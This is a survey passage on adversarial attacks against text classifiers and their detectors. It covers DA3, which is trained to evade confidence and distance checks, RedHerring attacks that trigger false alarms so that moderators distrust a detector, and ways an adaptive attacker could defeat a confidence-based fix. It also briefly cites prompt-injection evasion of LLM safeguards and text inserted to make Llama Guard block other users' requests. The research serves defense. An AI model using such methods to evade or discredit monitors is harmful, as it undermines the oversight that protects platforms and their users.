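Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *DA3*, trained an attack to avoid detection. They noticed that classifiers are usually less confident about attacked texts than about ordinary ones, and that the vectors of attacked texts tend to lie farther from those of the training texts. Their attack uses a masked language model, as BERT-Attack does, but they first trained the model to propose words that reduce both differences. This training requires full access to the victim classifier.

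They then counted an attack as successful only if it changed the label and evaded a detector. One of the two detectors flags low confidence, and the other flags vectors far from the training data. The table gives the share of correctly classified texts on which each attack succeeded. In the MRPC task, the classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Dataset and classifier | Attack | Wrong label | Also passes confidence check | Also passes distance check |
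|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | TextFooler | 95.2% | 53.5% | 91.9% |
| SST-2, BERT | BERT-Attack | 58.4% | 33.6% | 55.0% |
| SST-2, BERT | DA3 | 77.2% | 54.2% | 75.1% |
| MRPC, RoBERTa | TextFooler | 94.6% | 35.5% | 94.6% |
| MRPC, RoBERTa | BERT-Attack | 97.3% | 35.0% | 97.0% |
| MRPC, RoBERTa | DA3 | 99.5% | 50.3% | 99.5% |

The confidence check stops 44% of TextFooler's successful attacks on SST-2 and more than 60% on MRPC, which is a good result for a detector that needs no extra computation. DA3 clearly outperforms the older attacks on MRPC, but its advantage over TextFooler on SST-2 is less than one point.

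As with FGWS, avoiding detection involves a tradeoff. When DA3 was trained without regard to confidence, it changed the label of 98.3% of SST-2 texts, but the confidence check caught just over half of these. When training included confidence, DA3 changed only 77.2% of labels, and the check caught 30% of them. Undetected successes rose from 47.3% to 54.2% of texts, a small net gain for the attacker. A simpler training objective did better on SST-2, with 63.0% undetected successes.

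The paper sets the thresholds at a "99% False Positive Rate" on the training texts. This is almost certainly wrong, because almost every attack would then trigger a flag too. It probably means that about 1% of training texts would trigger one. The false positive rate in use could be higher, because the classifier is likely to be more confident about texts it was trained on than about new ones.

Three judges also read 50 pairs of original and altered texts from SST-2. They gave the altered texts the correct label in 68% of cases and the originals in 74%. They rated how well the altered texts preserved the meaning at 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for TextFooler. The sample is small, but the altered texts don't seem worse than those of older attacks.

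These experiments didn't test DA3 against FGWS, RS&V, RDE or RTD-Guard. Its results matter most for detectors that work better when attacks stop near the decision boundary. RTD-Guard looks for words that don't belong, and DA3 isn't directly trained to avoid them, although a model trained to stay close to ordinary text may produce fewer of them.

### Two defenses called TextShield

Two unrelated defenses are called TextShield, and only one comes with an adaptive test. *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that computes four gradient-based measures of each word's importance and learns from labeled attacks which patterns are suspicious. If it flags a text, a corrector replaces the most important words with their most frequent synonyms. With BERT on AG's News, accuracy was 89.5 to 90.2% under four attacks but 63.0% under BERT-Attack, even though the detector's training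 data included texts from BERT-Attack.

All of these attacks targeted the undefended classifier, which also affects the comparison with other defenses. The undefended accuracies under PWWS match those in the original SEM study to the decimal in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, and some of the SEM figures match too. In that study, the attacks ran directly on the encoded classifiers. Shen and colleagues therefore seem to compare static results for TextShield with SEM results from harder conditions. With BERT on AG's News, TextShield led SEM by 1 to 2 points, which an adaptive test could easily reverse.

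The other system, *TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020), protects Chinese classifiers that detect abusive and pornographic posts. The attacks replace characters with ones that look or sound alike, so they resemble misspellings more than synonyms. A translation model first tries to restore the original characters, and the classifier then uses each character's shape and pronunciation as well as its meaning. In adaptive tests, the defense reduced the attacks' success rate against abuse detection by 74.5%. We can infer little from this result about how well a defense against synonyms would hold up, because a lookalike character's shape contains evidence of the original, while a synonym usually has no such evidence.

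The attacker's access to a detector's output varies widely across these studies. In the tests of RDE and DA3, the attack never queries the detector. *RedHerring Attack* assumes the attacker can see labels and confidence scores from both the classifier and the detector, but uses them to cause false alarms. A real service might reveal only whether a post appeared or went to a moderator. Each query would then give the attacker less information, but an attack that needs only labels could still use the result.

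## RedHerring: attacks that make a detector raise false alarms

An attacker who can't evade a detector could try to discredit it instead. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert describes texts that the classifier labels correctly but the detector reports as attacks. Moderators who check these reports find nothing wrong. If this happens often, they lose time and may stop trusting the detector, and the company may switch it off, which would leave the classifier without a detector when ordinary word-substitution attacks occur.

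### Harmless texts that set off the alarm

Rusert imagines a website that screens posts in two steps. The classifier rejects posts with certain labels, such as spam, and the detector checks the rest. If the detector flags a post, a moderator reads it along with both systems' results. A spammer could send many messages that aren't spam but trigger the detector, wait until the company stops using the detector, and then go back to disguising real spam.

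In Rusert's other example, the classifier recognizes a post as hate speech and the detector flags it too. This example doesn't fit the two-step design, because the website would reject the post before the detector ran. The attack makes more sense with posts that the classifier rightly lets through.

RedHerring adds words instead of replacing them. BERT suggests words that fit the context, and the attack keeps additions that push the detector toward an alarm without making the classifier's label wrong. In one film review, it changed "make the formula feel fresh" to "make the formula feel more fresh", and in another it changed "immaculate" performances to "generally immaculate" ones. ALBERT still labeled both sentences correctly, with 93% and 83% confidence, but WDR flagged them. Some additions are less natural, such as "somewhat heavily flawed" in a third review, which is poor English and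 slightly changes the meaning.

### Results with three detectors

Rusert tested WDR, FGWS and UAPAD on AG's News, IMDb, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film-review sentences that other studies call MR. The tests used three BERT-family classifiers on every dataset, plus T5, which outputs its label as text, on the two datasets of short sentences, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes.

*On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) introduced UAPAD. This detector first computes a single shift of the word vectors that changes the classifier's label for most texts, then adds a weakened version of it to every incoming text. If the label changes, UAPAD flags the text, on the assumption that attacked texts lie closer to the decision boundary than ordinary ones. It runs the classifier twice per text and needs none of the classifier's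 training data. With BERT on AG's News, its accuracy was 94 to 96% when the test included only successful attacks, and 86 to 92% when it also included failed ones.

No text in Rusert's main test is designed to fool the classifier, so a detector's accuracy is the share of texts it doesn't flag. RedHerring lowered this accuracy by an average of 62 points for FGWS and 39 points each for WDR and UAPAD. The table shows the share of texts each detector flagged before and after the attack, averaged over the three BERT-family classifiers.

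| Dataset | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 13.0% → 39.5% | 16.7% → 65.1% | 12.7% → 58.0% |
| IMDb | 13.8% → 34.2% | 10.8% → 82.0% | 23.2% → 43.7% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 34.0% → 87.5% | 16.1% → 86.2% | 24.9% → 73.9% |
| SST-2 | 37.1% → 91.6% | 25.5% → 85.2% | 32.8% → 74.1% |

The classifiers became more accurate, by an average of 3 points when the attack targeted WDR and 8 points when it targeted FGWS or UAPAD. This is because RedHerring rejects additions that would produce a wrong label but accepts those that correct one. With ALBERT on AG's News, FGWS flagged 685 of 1,000 altered texts, and the classifier labeled 673 of them correctly.

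T5 was no harder to attack. WDR flagged about 95% of the altered sentences and FGWS about 90%. Rusert argues that stronger classifiers make RedHerring easier, since they are more likely to keep the right label. The T5 results are consistent with this, although T5 is well behind current language models.

The three detectors lost the most accuracy on short texts, with average drops of 58 points on Rotten Tomatoes and 52 on SST-2, compared with 40 on AG's News and 37 on IMDb. One extra word changes a 20-word sentence more than a 200-word review. However, the accuracy of FGWS fell as much on IMDb as on Rotten Tomatoes.

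Rusert suggests that FGWS is the most vulnerable detector because it doesn't replace common words or words without synonyms. That could explain why FGWS misses some attacks, but not why it raises false alarms, since it raises an alarm only when its replacements lower the classifier's confidence. The threshold may matter more. Rusert's version flagged any drop of more than 5 percentage points on every dataset, whereas Mozes and colleagues tuned the threshold to limit false alarms. A higher threshold would make false alarms harder to provoke, but FGWS would miss more attacks.

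The detectors also raised many false alarms without any attack, flagging between 8% and 51% of unaltered texts depending on the dataset and classifier. The 51% figure means little because it comes from a DistilBERT classifier that labeled only 55.7% of SST-2 sentences correctly. But WDR also flagged 45% of unaltered Rotten Tomatoes sentences with an ALBERT classifier that was right 84.8% of the time, so moderators would have good reason to distrust that detector even without an attack.

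The paper's "false positive rates" of 12 to 80% exclude these background alarms and measure only the increase caused by RedHerring. The actual rates on altered texts ranged from 25 to 97%.

### What false alarms do to the people who read them

Three annotators judged 40 RedHerring texts, 40 PWWS texts and 40 untouched ones. They saw each text with the classifier's label and the detector's result, and decided whether someone had altered the text to mislead the classifier. Their majority verdict agreed with the detector on 41% of RedHerring texts, 67% of PWWS texts and 87% of untouched texts. The annotators had only fair agreement with one another, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.31 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

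With 40 texts per group, each percentage has a margin of error of 10 to 15 points, but the gap between 41 and 67% is probably real. It's less clear that the study measured trust. The classifier's label was meant to be right on the RedHerring texts, so annotators who rejected the detector's flag were usually right. The instructions also said twice that the detector could make mistakes. A better test of trust would show one group of moderators a run of false alarms, then measure whether they dismiss more real attacks than a group that hadn't seen the false alarms.

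Studies of other alarm systems suggest how people might respond to a detector's false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* summarizes research in which frequent false alarms reduced operators' trust, slowed their responses and made them respond less often. The evidence on drivers is more mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers followed collision warnings about equally often at different false alarm rates.

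Security analysts, whose job includes checking alarms, are probably closer to content moderators. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners, and 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms. They also describe the 2013 break-in at the retailer Target. A new $1.6 million detection system found the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Security staff had also switched off a function that could have deleted the malware automatically.

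Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, who attributed most of their unwanted alarms to "benign triggers", which are correct alarms with a legitimate explanation. They distinguished these from false alarms, which have no security event behind them. An alarm on a RedHerring text fits neither category well, because the detector correctly flags deliberate tampering but the classifier's label needs no correction. A moderator who knows about RedHerring could treat a series of such flags from one account as evidence against the sender rather than the detector. This would be difficult with a single post, because an ordinary reviewer might write "feel more fresh".

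### Consulting the classifier's confidence

Rusert proposes a simple fix that requires no retraining. When the detector flags a text, the system checks the classifier's confidence in its label and cancels the flag if that confidence is above a cutoff C. Ordinary attacks usually leave confidence low, whereas RedHerring can succeed without lowering it.

With C at about 0.9, FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring texts from AG's News rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, close to the 83.3% it had on untouched texts. Its accuracy on successful PWWS attacks fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. The results for WDR were similar but slightly weaker. Rusert excluded UAPAD because it doesn't produce a detection score, although the check needs only the detector's yes-or-no output and the classifier's confidence.

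AG's News suits this check because low confidence is a particularly good sign of an attack there. On film reviews, the classifier is more often unsure about ordinary sentences. The check would clear only three of the five RedHerring examples Rusert prints from Rotten Tomatoes. The classifier's confidence in the other two was 83% and 58%.

The check would probably fail against an attacker who knows about it. To cause false alarms, the attacker would need texts that the classifier still labels correctly, but with less than 90% confidence. This should be easier than changing the label, which ordinary attacks can do for most news items.

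An attacker who wants a wrong label could instead continue the attack until the classifier is more than 90% confident in that label. The check would then cancel any flag the detector raised. On AG's News, FGWS alone caught most of the TextFooler and BAE attacks that Yin and colleagues had continued to 90% confidence, but with the check it would catch practically none of them.

Few PWWS attacks reached such high confidence in the VoteTRANS tests. But in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018), 90% of the altered spam messages received a wrong label with more than 90% confidence. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026), Yao, Zhou and colleagues found that an attacker who knew about a confidence safeguard on large language models got past it almost every time.

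Rusert also retrained WDR on RedHerring texts from Rotten Tomatoes, then ran the attack against the new detector on 500 other sentences. Accuracy rose from 11.0% to 16.4% with RoBERTa, from 2.8% to 11.6% with ALBERT and from 4.0% to 12.4% with T5. The retrained detector still flagged at least 83% of the altered texts. This test was harder than the one for the confidence check, because the attack could adapt to the retrained detector, while the check was applied only after the attack had finished altering the texts. The results therefore don't show that the check is the better fix.

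### Who reads the flags, how many there are and what they trigger

Suppose a service receives 10,000 ordinary posts a day. At the rate measured on AG's News, FGWS would flag about 1,670 of them. If an attacker added 500 RedHerring texts, the moderators would have about 325 more flags to review, an increase of roughly 20%. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would flag only 100 ordinary posts, so even if RedHerring worked half as well against it, the attack would more than double the number of flags. The moderators would notice that increase more easily, though, and could trace it to the accounts responsible.

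A detector's false positive rate on ordinary texts doesn't predict its rate on altered ones. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text, with thresholds set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. When the human texts were altered, the detectors flagged anywhere from 0 to 100% of them, depending on the detector and the alteration. Word-level changes produced almost no false alarms, so the danger depends on what the detector measures.

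Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily improve the final decisions. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had 373 people judge whether statements were truthful, with the help of predictions from a fictitious AI system. The more confident the prediction, the more people departed from it, especially when it called a statement a lie. Their changes either lowered accuracy or made no difference. Trained moderators may do better than these participants, who were members of the public judging personal stories. Even so, an operator should measure the accuracy of the reviewers and the detector together.

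If a system automatically blocks flagged texts, false alarms can shut out legitimate users. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) inserted short pieces of text into other people's requests, which caused Llama Guard 3, a model that screens requests to chatbots, to block over 97% of them. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) used altered images that users might unknowingly include in their requests, with success rates of up to about 86%.

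A RedHerring attacker writes the posts that raise the false alarms, so automatic blocking would mostly remove the attacker's own messages and save moderators from reading them. But at the rates Rusert measured, it would also remove at least 8% of ordinary posts, and often far more, even when nobody was attacking.
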